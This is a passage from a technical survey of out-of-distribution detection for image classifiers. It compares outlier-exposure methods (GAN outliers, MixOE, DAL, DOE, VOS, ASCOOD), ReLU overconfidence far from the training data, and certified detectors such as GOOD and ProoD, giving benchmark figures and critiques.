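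Both sets had 100 points, but the large square was 2.5 times as wide as the small one, so the outliers in the small square were 6.25 times as dense. Lee and colleagues expect the large square to work equally well with more outliers, so the advantage of nearby outliers is that fewer are needed. This advantage grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, the same difference in width would make the larger volume about 9,500 times the smaller one, and a CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values.

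To produce outliers near the known pictures, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture is real. An ordinary GAN learns to imitate its training pictures. Lee and colleagues added a term for the classifier's uncertainty. With x for a known picture and x′ for a generated one, the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

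β · average of KL(u ‖ p(x′)) + average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(x′))

The first term pushes generated pictures away from regions where the classifier is confident. The other two keep them similar enough to known pictures that the discriminator misclassifies them. Together, the three terms should place the generated pictures at the edge of the known data.

Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, and then the classifier, which learns to give every class the same probability for a generated picture. The discriminator's update raises the objective, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to argue that the procedure must converge because it steadily lowers the objective.

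With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and LSUN scenes as the unknown pictures, training with the GAN lowered the FPR95 from 86.0% to 60.9%, whereas using real house numbers as outliers raised it to 89.5%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tuned the training on 1,000 pictures from each unknown set. An ordinary GAN often helped too, but less, so some of the benefit may come from training on imperfect imitations of known pictures, regardless of where those imitations lie.

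### Collecting outliers

A collected set of outliers should be varied and resemble the pictures the classifier will receive. It should exclude the known classes, since the network would learn to be unsure about them. It should also exclude the unfamiliar classes used in the test, or the test will no longer measure how well the network detects classes it has not seen.

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, describe an earlier study whose training outliers overlapped with its test classes. It used ImageNet pictures as outliers and tested on birds and dogs, which ImageNet also contains. Their own outliers came from WebVision, about 2.4 million web pictures found by searching for the ImageNet classes. Because they planned to test on aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, they removed 491,000 pictures from related searches. This filter relies on the search term,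 so it could miss an aircraft in the background of a picture found under another term. Training used at most 70,000 of the remaining 1.9 million pictures.

Much of the early work relied on 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators had built it automatically by searching the web for tens of thousands of English nouns, including slurs. After Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane pointed out its offensive content in 2020, the creators withdrew the collection and asked others to delete their copies. They considered the collection too large, and its 32-pixel-wide pictures too small, to clean by hand. Researchers still trained on parts of it in later work, often on a filtered subset of 300,000 pictures.

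Other researchers switched to Tiny ImageNet, which makes overlap harder to avoid because several common test sets also come from ImageNet. Removing the shared classes, as in the AOE experiments, does not remove the shared style. Results with different outlier sets are therefore hard to compare, even when the known classes and test sets are the same.

### Mixing known pictures with outliers

Collected outliers may still lie too far from the known classes. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues plotted the features of a network that recognised one group of similar classes. The features of the WebVision outliers surrounded those of plainly different objects. New classes of the same kind as the known ones covered a much wider area that partly overlapped the known classes, and the outliers did not reach it.

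Their method, MixOE, fills this gap by blending each outlier x′ with a known picture x of class y:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′

The target for the blend mixes the correct label with equal probabilities in the same proportions. With four classes and λ = 0.6, the correct class gets 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 and each of the others gets 0.1. Confidence should therefore fall steadily as a picture changes from known to unknown. Another version pastes a rectangle from one picture into the other instead of blending them. At each training step, MixOE draws a random λ, makes the mixed pictures and adds their cross-entropy to the ordinary loss.

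Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten passes through the training data and tested it on classes they had left out, such as new bird species, and on objects of other kinds. The figures below are FPR95, averaged over three ways of choosing the left-out classes, and MixOE is the version that pastes rectangles:

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | MSP | OE | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
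| Aircraft | new aircraft | 78.6% | 79.9% | 70.5% |
| Aircraft | other objects | 28.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Cars | new cars | 43.9% | 47.5% | 31.1% |
| Cars | other objects | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Butterflies | new butterflies | 67.2% | 69.0% | 59.8% |
| Butterflies | other objects | 11.5% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Birds | new birds | 77.6% | 78.6% | 73.3% |
| Birds | other objects | 31.3% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

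OE removes most of the errors on other objects but slightly increases errors on new classes of the same kind. MixOE improves on the MSP in every row, although it still accepts almost three quarters of the new birds. It also raises classification accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average, probably because blends close to known pictures act as extra training data.

Blending known pictures with each other, without any outliers, also improved the detection of new classes, but by less, and it rarely helped with other objects. Combining this blending with ordinary OE lowered accuracy by up to ten points. The network then received different targets for similar pictures, since a blend of two known classes can look much like an outlier.

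In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) mix the two pictures' logits instead of their pixels. On birds, this gave an FPR95 of 12.8%, worse than MixOE's 3.5% at the same setting. When they added a penalty that keeps a blended picture's logits close to the blend of the two pictures' logits, both rates fell below 1%, but MixOE lost five points of accuracy. Since 3.5% is far below the 73.3% in the table, their test was probably much easier, so these figures should only be compared with others from their study.

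### Searching for the worst outliers

Another approach changes the outliers in whatever way makes the current network do worst on them. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, justify this with a bound on the loss after OE training. With high probability,

loss with real unknown inputs ≤ lowest possible loss with training outliers + α · L · W + sampling error

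Both losses include the classification loss on known pictures, and α is the weight of the outlier term. W is the Wasserstein distance between the training outliers and the real unknown inputs, which is the smallest average distance the outliers would have to move to match the unknown inputs. For example, moving points from 0 and 1 to 2 and 3 gives a distance of 2. L is the highest rate at which the outlier loss can change with distance.

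DAL trains on the worst set of outliers within a distance ρ of the collected ones. The remaining distance to the real unknown inputs is then at most W − ρ, or zero if ρ is larger than W. For any given network, moving the outliers by ρ raises their loss by at most L · ρ, so the new bound is never looser than the old one. The new bound does not guarantee good detection, because L can be very large for a deep network. If ρ is too large, the altered outliers may resemble known pictures.

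DAL searches in feature space. At each training step it adds a small random vector p to the features of each outlier and changes p by gradient steps that increase

OE loss of the changed features − γ · ‖p‖₁

DAL raises the penalty weight γ when the average size of p exceeds ρ and lowers it when the average is smaller. The network then learns to assign equal probability to every class when given the changed features. On the CIFAR benchmarks, DAL's average FPR95 was 2.0 to 13.5 percentage points lower than OE's.

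DOE changes the network's weights instead. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, start from the fact that, for a layer with weights M and input z,

M(I + αA)z = M(z + αAz)

Changing the weights therefore has the same effect as changing the layer's input. Their proof that this amounts to changing the original picture requires every layer to be invertible, which is not true of ordinary image classifiers. They also assume that the changed inputs are still outliers.

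At each step, DOE finds a small change to the weights for which the outlier loss is far from its best value, using the size of a gradient as an estimate of how far. It computes the outlier loss with the changed weights and the classification loss with the original ones, and then updates the network. For CIFAR the outliers were Tiny ImageNet pictures, and for ImageNet-1K they came from ImageNet-21K. The average FPR95 was as follows:

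| Known classes | MSP | OE | MixOE | VOS | DOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.8% | 12.4% | 13.6% | 31.6% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% | 45.7% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 25.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 75.3% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 87.9% | 59.8% |

MixOE did slightly worse than OE here, but these test sets contain textures, house numbers and scenes, so they do not test the similar classes MixOE was designed for. On a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, DOE had an FPR95 of 41.6%, compared with 53.6% for OE.

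Random changes to the weights give much of DOE's gain, without a search for the worst change. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, they lowered the FPR95 from OE's 45.7% to about 32.5%, almost two thirds of DOE's full improvement. Small worst-case changes to the input, as in ordinary adversarial training, lowered it only to 45.2%.

*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (DivOE, 2023) also uses gradient steps on the input. It applies them to part of each batch of outliers, pushing those pictures towards the known data. A limit ε controls the size of the change and can vary within the batch. The network then trains on both the changed and unchanged pictures. Adversarial training gave a weak result in the DOE experiments, which is a reason for caution about this approach, although that control did not use DivOE's mixture of changed and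 unchanged outliers.

### Sampling outliers in feature space

VOS, the method of Du and colleagues, starts from the same class means μ_k and shared covariance matrix Σ as the Mahalanobis distance score. It treats each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around its mean. With m features, the density at a point v is

p_k(v) = exp(−½ (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k)) / ((2π)^(m/2) · |Σ|^(1/2))

VOS draws points from each Gaussian and keeps those with p_k(v) below a small threshold ε. In practice, it draws many points, such as 10,000 per class, and keeps the least likely. It computes their energy with the network's last layer and adds a loss that trains the network to separate them from known inputs by energy.

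With a single feature, the least likely of 10,000 points lies almost four standard deviations from the mean, at the edge of the class. With many features, the method selects much less extreme points. If a class were Gaussian with 512 features, the least likely of 10,000 points would have a Mahalanobis distance from the mean only about 12% larger than a typical point's.

Real features also need not be Gaussian, and Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds when there are many classes. Results from Wang, Ye and colleagues are consistent with this doubt. Compared with the energy score of an ordinary network, VOS lowered the FPR95 from 37.8% to 31.6% on CIFAR-10, but raised it from 71.6% to 73.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 71.1% to 87.9% on ImageNet-1K. Wang, Ye and colleagues add that outliers made in feature space do little to improve the layers that compute the features.

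Dream-OOD turns such outliers into pictures. It trains an image network to produce features that match the class-name representations of a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures from text. It then picks unlikely points in this feature space and has the diffusion model turn them into pictures. Training on these pictures can update the whole classifier, including the layers that compute features. The disadvantages are that generating the pictures takes extra computation and that the method depends on what the diffusion model has learned to generate.

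### Changing the pixels that identify the class

In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026), Regmi makes outliers from known pictures by damaging the object and keeping the background. The method, ASCOOD, is meant for classifiers that rely on the background. For example, a classifier that recognises waterbirds from the water around them would treat an empty lake as a known picture.

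ASCOOD computes the gradient G of the correct class's logit with respect to the pixels. It keeps the largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and adds a large multiple of the result to the picture:

x′ = x + α · G_inv

Like I-ODIN, the method relies on the selected pixels showing the object. Adding the gradient should also raise the logit of the correct class, which makes the damaged picture a difficult outlier. But the logit is certain to rise only for small steps, and damaging the object requires a large one.

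At each training step, ASCOOD creates these outliers with the current network and trains the network to assign equal probability to every class for them. It also standardises each feature vector by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, so that all vectors have the same length.

To find out whether the direction of the change matters, Regmi compared adding the gradient with subtracting it and with shuffling the selected pixels. The unknown pictures showed new car models or new aircraft, and the figures are AUROCs:

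| Training | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 87.1% | 80.5% |
| Shuffled pixels | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| Gradient subtracted | 86.3% | 83.6% |
| Gradient added | 91.9% | 89.8% |

Damaging the object is therefore not enough, and on cars two of the three versions did worse than ordinary training. Standardising the features contributes less, since ASCOOD still reached 90.2% on cars and 88.7% on aircraft without it. The advantage of adding the gradient also depends on the measure, since all three versions had a similar FPR95 on aircraft, between 47.9% and 50.2%. Regmi counts unknown pictures as the positive class when calculating FPR95.

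The benefit was largest where the background was misleading. On the empty backgrounds in the Waterbirds test, the MSP had an AUROC of 77.2%, OE 92.6% and ASCOOD 97.5%. OE used photographs of cars as outliers, so even unrelated pictures helped a great deal.

Regmi also compared these methods on 100 ImageNet classes. SCALE, which only rescales the features of a finished network, is included as a baseline without retraining. The figures are again AUROCs:

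| Method | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Textures | Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.9% | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| SCALE | 97.3% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| VOS | 94.3% | 83.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.1% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| ASCOOD | 95.7% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

ASCOOD's lead over Dream-OOD comes mostly from textures. On a harder set of similar classes, the two were almost equal, with ASCOOD at 83.9% and Dream-OOD at 83.3%. Dream-OOD's average is lower than SCALE's, so generating outliers with a diffusion model was not worth the extra work in this test.

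### Synthetic outliers in street scenes

An object detector has to find objects as well as classify them. It often treats an unknown object as background and reports nothing, so there is no detection to give an OOD score to. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) therefore trained detectors to find unknown objects as an additional class.

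The researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to paint them into real street photographs, either in place of known objects or on empty road. This produced 10,702 pictures with 82,197 known and 15,604 unknown objects. A second detector, Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, then checked each painted area. If it found the requested object, it drew a tighter box around it. If Stable Diffusion had replaced a car with another car, the researchers restored the original, and if the area was empty, they deleted the box.

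The tests used photographs of real obstacles and animals and measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. The best versions scored 57.6% on the RoadObstacle benchmark, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. The strongest earlier method, which searches for unknown objects by text prompt, scored 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%.

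Ilyas and colleagues also trained VOS on the same street photographs, without the painted objects. On RoadObstacle, VOS found 16 of 557 unknown objects, while their detector found 474. VOS learns to score the boxes that a detector proposes, but not to propose boxes for unknown objects. Their detector also raised 471 false alarms, so about half of its reports of unknown objects were wrong.

Three further experiments show what the outliers contributed. The figures are average precision for one of the detectors:

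| Training pictures | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic outliers | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| A quarter of the pictures with outliers | 46.4% | 26.1% | 29.9% |
| All pictures with outliers | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.2% |
| Without 20 object types found in the tests | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Without 20 other object types | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% |

Training on a quarter of the altered pictures gave most of the gain. Overlap between the painted objects and the test objects explains little of it, since removing the 20 of 90 painted types that also appeared in the test lowered performance by at most 1.7 points. However, all the detectors had already been trained on large general collections of labelled objects, which probably included many of the "unknown" objects.

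Wrong labels did more harm. Stable Diffusion had repainted 1,307 cars still as cars, and labelling them as unknown lowered the average precision for cars from 54.7% to 51.0%. The detectors also lost some accuracy on known objects, especially rare types that the painted objects had replaced. In a comparison with ordinary training, average precision fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 1.2 points for cars.

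### Learning from unlabelled inputs after deployment

A deployed classifier receives real unknown inputs, though nobody has marked which ones they are. Lu and colleagues describe two methods that learn from this mixture, WOODS and SAL. Both assume that the unlabelled inputs follow

P_wild = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out

where π is the unknown share, P_in is the distribution of the training data and P_out is that of the unknown inputs.

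WOODS trains the detector to accept as few unlabelled inputs as possible while still accepting 95% of the labelled known ones and classifying them well. Suppose π, the share of unlabelled inputs that are unknown, is 10%. The detector then accepts 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the unlabelled inputs correctly, plus a tenth of its false positive rate. The 85.5% is fixed, so the detector can accept fewer inputs only by rejecting more unknown ones, and training doesn't require labels showing which inputs are unknown.

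SAL first picks out likely outliers from unlabelled data and then trains a classifier to separate them from the labelled known data. To find them, it computes the gradient of the classification loss for each unlabelled input, using the network's own prediction as the label. It selects inputs whose gradients differ strongly from the average gradient on known data in the main direction of variation.

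The selection works less well when unknown inputs are rare. If SAL's threshold wrongly selects 5% of known inputs, 10,000 unlabelled inputs with π = 10% yield 450 selected known inputs and up to 1,000 unknown ones. With π = 1%, they yield 495 known inputs and at most 100 unknown ones, so most of the selected "outliers" are known inputs.

Both methods also assume that known inputs look the same after deployment as they did in training. If a hospital replaces its scanner, every new picture differs from the training data, and the detector may learn to flag the scanner instead of unknown diseases. Lu and colleagues warn that the unlabelled data can mislead the detector if later unknown inputs are of a different kind, and that the additional training requires more computation.

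## Bounding confidence far from the training data

Training on outliers lowers a classifier's confidence on similar inputs, but no collection of outliers covers every possible input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common type of network, approaches 100% as an input is scaled up in almost any direction. Several later methods change the network or its training to provably limit confidence, either very far from the training data or in a small region around an out-of-distribution image.

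### Why confidence grows with distance

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are

f(x) = Vx + b

where the matrix V and the vector b are constant.

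When an input x is multiplied by a growing number a, the result ax moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left, and beyond some value of a it stays in one region. From there on, the logit of class k is a · (v_k · x) + b_k, where v_k is row k of V. The class with the largest slope v_k · x eventually has the largest logit, and its margin over the other classes grows linearly with a.

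Suppose a classifier has two classes, with logits 0.2a and 0.1a:

| a | Lead of the top logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

A high softmax temperature only delays this. With a temperature of 1,000, the confidence reaches 99.995% at a = 100,000.

The theorem covers networks with a linear last layer and ReLUs or leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The network may also include convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling. No region's matrix V may have two identical rows, because the logits of those two classes would then rise at the same rate. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a trained network. "Almost every direction" excludes directions in which two classes' logits tie for the largest slope.

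Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input separately, bounds the logits and so prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%. The bound can still be too high to help, since a logit lead of 10 is enough for 99.995% confidence.

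### Inputs with valid pixel values

The theorem also applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so valid images never reach the limit the theorem describes.

Hein and colleagues tested whether something similar happens within the valid range. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then reset every value above 1 to 1, which made the images valid again. Each of the four networks they tested still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of these images. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at 1, so the image is mostly white with darker specks. These networks were therefore extremely overconfident on valid images too, but this is an experimental result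 and does not follow from the theorem.

### Outliers close to the known classes

The confidence loss of Lee and colleagues uses outliers at the edge of the known data and relies on low confidence extending outwards from there. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that confidence usually will not stay low farther out. To keep it from approaching 100%, at least two classes would have to tie for the largest slope in every region that extends to infinity, and the loss does not require this.

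They tested the argument on two clouds of points in a plane, centred 20 units apart. A network trained with outliers close to the clouds was highly confident at many points elsewhere in a square 100 units wide. When the outliers covered the whole square, this high confidence away from the clouds disappeared. In Lee and colleagues' similar experiment, however, low confidence extended beyond the outliers. Both results are possible because the loss does not determine the network's confidence beyond the outliers.

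Vernekar and colleagues recommend adding a class for outliers instead. Confidence still approaches 100% far from the training data, but it can do so for the correct class, the outlier class. If outliers surround the known data, the outlier logit has to become the largest in every outward direction, and it may well remain the largest farther out. In the same test, the network with the added class classified the distant points as outliers.

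Lee and colleagues found that adding a class for outliers worked less well than their confidence loss. Vernekar and colleagues suspect this was because the generated outliers did not surround the known data. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the same kind of generator together with a classifier on the two clouds, the generated points covered only part of the clouds' edge.

An ordinary added outlier class has not been proven to score highest far from the training data, and it does not always do so. Rashid and colleagues trained networks with such a class on real images and tested them on random noise multiplied by 10,000. The average FPR95 over five training runs was 20% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for house numbers, each with an error bar of 20 points. These figures are consistent with one CIFAR-10 run and four house-number runs accepting every distant input and the other runs accepting none.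 OE accepted every distant input on CIFAR-10.

### Low confidence around noise images

Hein and colleagues proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which lowers confidence in a neighbourhood of each outlier. The outliers are blurred noise images z, and training minimises

average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of the highest log-confidence within ε of z

"Within ε" means that each pixel value may change by at most ε, which they set to 0.3. At each training step, 40 small gradient steps search this neighbourhood for the image with the highest confidence, and the network then learns to be less confident on it. They compared ACET with a simpler version, CEDA, that uses the noise images without the search. For CIFAR-10 the results were as follows:

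| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence on noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Average confidence on noise altered to raise it | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| FPR95, house numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| FPR95, CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Classification error | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.4% |

Plain noise training fails when someone alters the noise. ACET largely fixes this without reducing accuracy, but neither method helps detect new classes that resemble the known ones.

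ACET provides no guarantee, because its search can miss the worst image in a neighbourhood. ACET networks are also still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them. When Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling test, the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After they reset the values to the valid range, the house-number network was still overconfident on half of the images.

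### A density model that limits confidence far away

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the architecture to obtain a guarantee. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), builds in the mixture that an ideal OE network would learn:

p_y = d · q_y + (1 − d)/K

Here q_y is the ordinary softmax probability, and d is the probability that the input is in-distribution. CCU estimates the density of the known pictures and the density of the outliers, each with a sum of 100 Gaussians, and computes d by dividing the first density by their sum. Every Gaussian for the outliers has to be wider than every Gaussian for the known pictures. Far from the data, the outlier density is therefore much larger than the other, so d approaches zero and every class gets a probability close to 1/K, however confident the softmax is.

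For example, two Gaussians centred at zero might model a single feature, with a standard deviation of 1 for the known data and 2 for the outliers. At a distance of 4 from zero, the known density is 0.005 times the outlier density. With ten classes, confidence there cannot exceed 10.4%.

Meinke and Hein derive a distance from the training data beyond which confidence stays below any chosen level above 1/K, where K is the number of classes. They also derive an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around a given input. They computed the largest balls around 200 noise images in which their method's confidence provably stays below 11% for ten classes, or 1.1% for CIFAR-100. They then searched these balls for images on which other methods were more confident than on a typical known picture. The search always succeeded against OE, but succeeded for at most 3.5% of the noise images against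 ACET.

Classification error was slightly higher than with ordinary training, at 5.8% rather than 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% rather than 23.3% on CIFAR-100. OE's error was 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on CIFAR-100. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 94.2%, about one point below OE.

CCU's guarantee is only useful far from real photographs, because sums of Gaussians describe pictures too crudely to separate a known class from a similar unknown one. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) computed CCU's limits on confidence around real pictures of unknown classes and found them too high to guarantee any detection.

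### Certified limits around unknown pictures

Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), which limits the classifier's confidence on every image within ε of a given image. It uses interval bound propagation, in which each pixel value x_i starts as the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, and each layer turns the intervals it receives into intervals for its own outputs.

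Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value is 2 · 0.6 − 3 · 0.1 = 0.9 and its smallest is 2 · 0.4 − 3 · 0.3 = −0.1. After the ReLU, the interval runs from 0 to 0.9.

In the last layer, GOOD computes how far each logit could exceed each of the others, and these differences limit the confidence. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, confidence is at most 15.5%. Training lowers the largest of these differences on outliers. The intervals always contain the true values, so the limit holds for every attack within ε.

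A guaranteed AUROC measures the effect on detection by comparing the confidence on a known picture with the certified limit for an unknown one, instead of with the unknown picture's actual confidence. With house numbers as the known classes and ε = 0.03, GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of at least 97.3% on all four unknown sets in the main test. Its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above that of ordinary training.

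CIFAR-10 was much harder. With ε = 0.01 and CIFAR-100 as the unknown pictures, applying the worst-case loss to every outlier guaranteed an AUROC of 54.2%. But the ordinary AUROC, measured on unaltered pictures, fell to 70.0%, compared with 92.4% for OE. The outliers included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so lowering confidence around them also lowered it on known pictures. Applying the worst-case loss only to the easiest 80% of outliers raised the ordinary AUROC to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed one to 42.3%. An attack on OE reduced its AUROC to 11.0%.

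On the same shallow type of network, this version of GOOD and ordinary training both reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Deeper networks can reach about 95%, but their interval bounds become too loose.

### Certifying a separate detector

ProoD avoids this restriction by certifying only a small extra network. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use the same mixture as CCU but compute d with a five-layer network that separates known pictures from outliers. They train it with interval bounds around the outliers. The classifier that provides q_y can have any architecture. Since q_y is at most 1,

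confidence ≤ 1/K + d_max · (K − 1)/K

where d_max is the certified limit on d within ε of the picture. With ten classes and d_max = 0.2, confidence is at most 28%, whatever the classifier outputs.

The small network also limits confidence far from the training data. Its last hidden layer uses ReLUs, whose outputs cannot be negative, and all the weights after them are negative. If at least one of these outputs keeps growing as the input is scaled up, d approaches zero and confidence approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which this fails and found none.

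They tested ProoD with ε = 0.01. The animal classes below are nine groups from ImageNet, and the attacked AUROC comes from the strongest attacks they could find:

| Known classes and unknown pictures | Method | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | OE | 94.9% | 91.1% | below 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
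| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | OE | 77.3% | 77.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 77.2% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| Animals, flowers | OE | 97.1% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Animals, flowers | ProoD | 97.3% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

ProoD barely reduces accuracy or ordinary detection, and its guarantees are tight, since real attacks bring the AUROC within a point of the guaranteed value. But the guarantees are weak. A guaranteed AUROC of 46.1% is worse than guessing, so an attacker can make most unknown pictures look more familiar than a typical known one. The small network alone guaranteed 57.1% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but its ordinary AUROC was only 62.9%. Meinke and colleagues shifted d upwards, which weakened the guarantee but brought ordinary detection close to OE's.

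A guaranteed AUROC also does not ensure that a detector works at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that neither ProoD nor any other method they knew of could give a useful limit on FPR95 under attack.

Methods without certificates are hard to judge, because an attack may fail only because it is weak. For ACET on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.5% under attack, while Meinke and colleagues measured 4.0%. The two groups trained different networks, so differences between their attacks explain at most part of the gap. However, Meinke and colleagues also found that published ACET networks were much less robust than earlier tests had suggested.

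### An extra class that always wins far away

Rashid and colleagues give the added outlier class a logit that grows faster than the others. In their method, PreLoad, the ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features g₁, …, g_m, as usual, while the extra logit uses their squares:

f_{K+1} = w₁g₁² + … + w_m g_m² + b

All the weights w are positive. Suppose there is a single feature g, and the logits are 5g for a known class and 0.1g² for the extra class. At g = 10 the known class has the larger logit (50 versus 10), but at g = 100 the extra class does (1,000 versus 500).

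Rashid and colleagues prove that no known class can approach 100% confidence as an input is scaled up, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU networks, under a condition like that in the original theorem, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction. Neither result gives a distance at which it starts to apply or limits confidence near the training data.

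PreLoad rejected every distant input in tests. On valid images, it did about as well as an ordinary added class. The average FPR95 over six unknown sets was 6.0% for PreLoad and 5.7% for the added class on CIFAR-10, and 25.9% for PreLoad and 27.5% for the added class on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.3% with ordinary training to 71.9% with PreLoad and 73.6% with the added class. Fine-tuning an already trained classifier with PreLoad kept accuracy at 76.8% but raised the average FPR95 to 39.5%.

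The guarantee therefore adds little for photographs. A check that all pixel values lie between 0 and 1 needs no training and would reject noise multiplied by 10,000. The guarantee is more useful for inputs without natural limits, such as some sensor readings.

### The size of the certified regions

CCU's guarantee far from the data covers an unlimited region, but that region contains few realistic pictures. GOOD and ProoD give guarantees around real unknown pictures, but only within tiny regions. For CIFAR-10, both used ε = 0.01, which allows each colour value to change by two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. GOOD used larger regions for simpler pictures, with ε = 0.03 for house numbers and 0.3 for handwritten digits. Meinke and colleagues also obtained guarantees for ProoD at about 0.03, although they had trained it for 0.01.

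Each certificate covers only a small region around one picture. A certificate for a photograph of a chimpanzee covers slightly altered copies of that photograph, but not another photograph of the same animal. These methods therefore protect against small deliberate changes, but do not limit how often a classifier is confident about new out-of-distribution pictures.

Randomised smoothing can certify larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. As *RRISE* (2026) explains for ordinary classifiers, if that answer has a probability p above one half and the noise has a standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within a distance of

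R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. This is the straight-line distance over all pixel values together, and changing every value of a CIFAR picture by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.55. The formula certifies an answer, not low confidence, but the answer could be "unknown" if the network were a detector.

The disadvantage is computing time. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per picture. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the sampling, but its guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

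## How the methods compare on common benchmarks

A certificate covers only altered copies of one picture, so researchers run a detector on test datasets to measure how often it accepts new unknown pictures. The results depend on their choice of datasets, networks and tuning rules, which often makes results from different papers hard to compare.

### The OpenOOD test sets

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, fixes these choices. It has four sets of known classes, each with near and far test sets:

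| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | digits (MNIST), house numbers, textures, scenes (Places365) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four |
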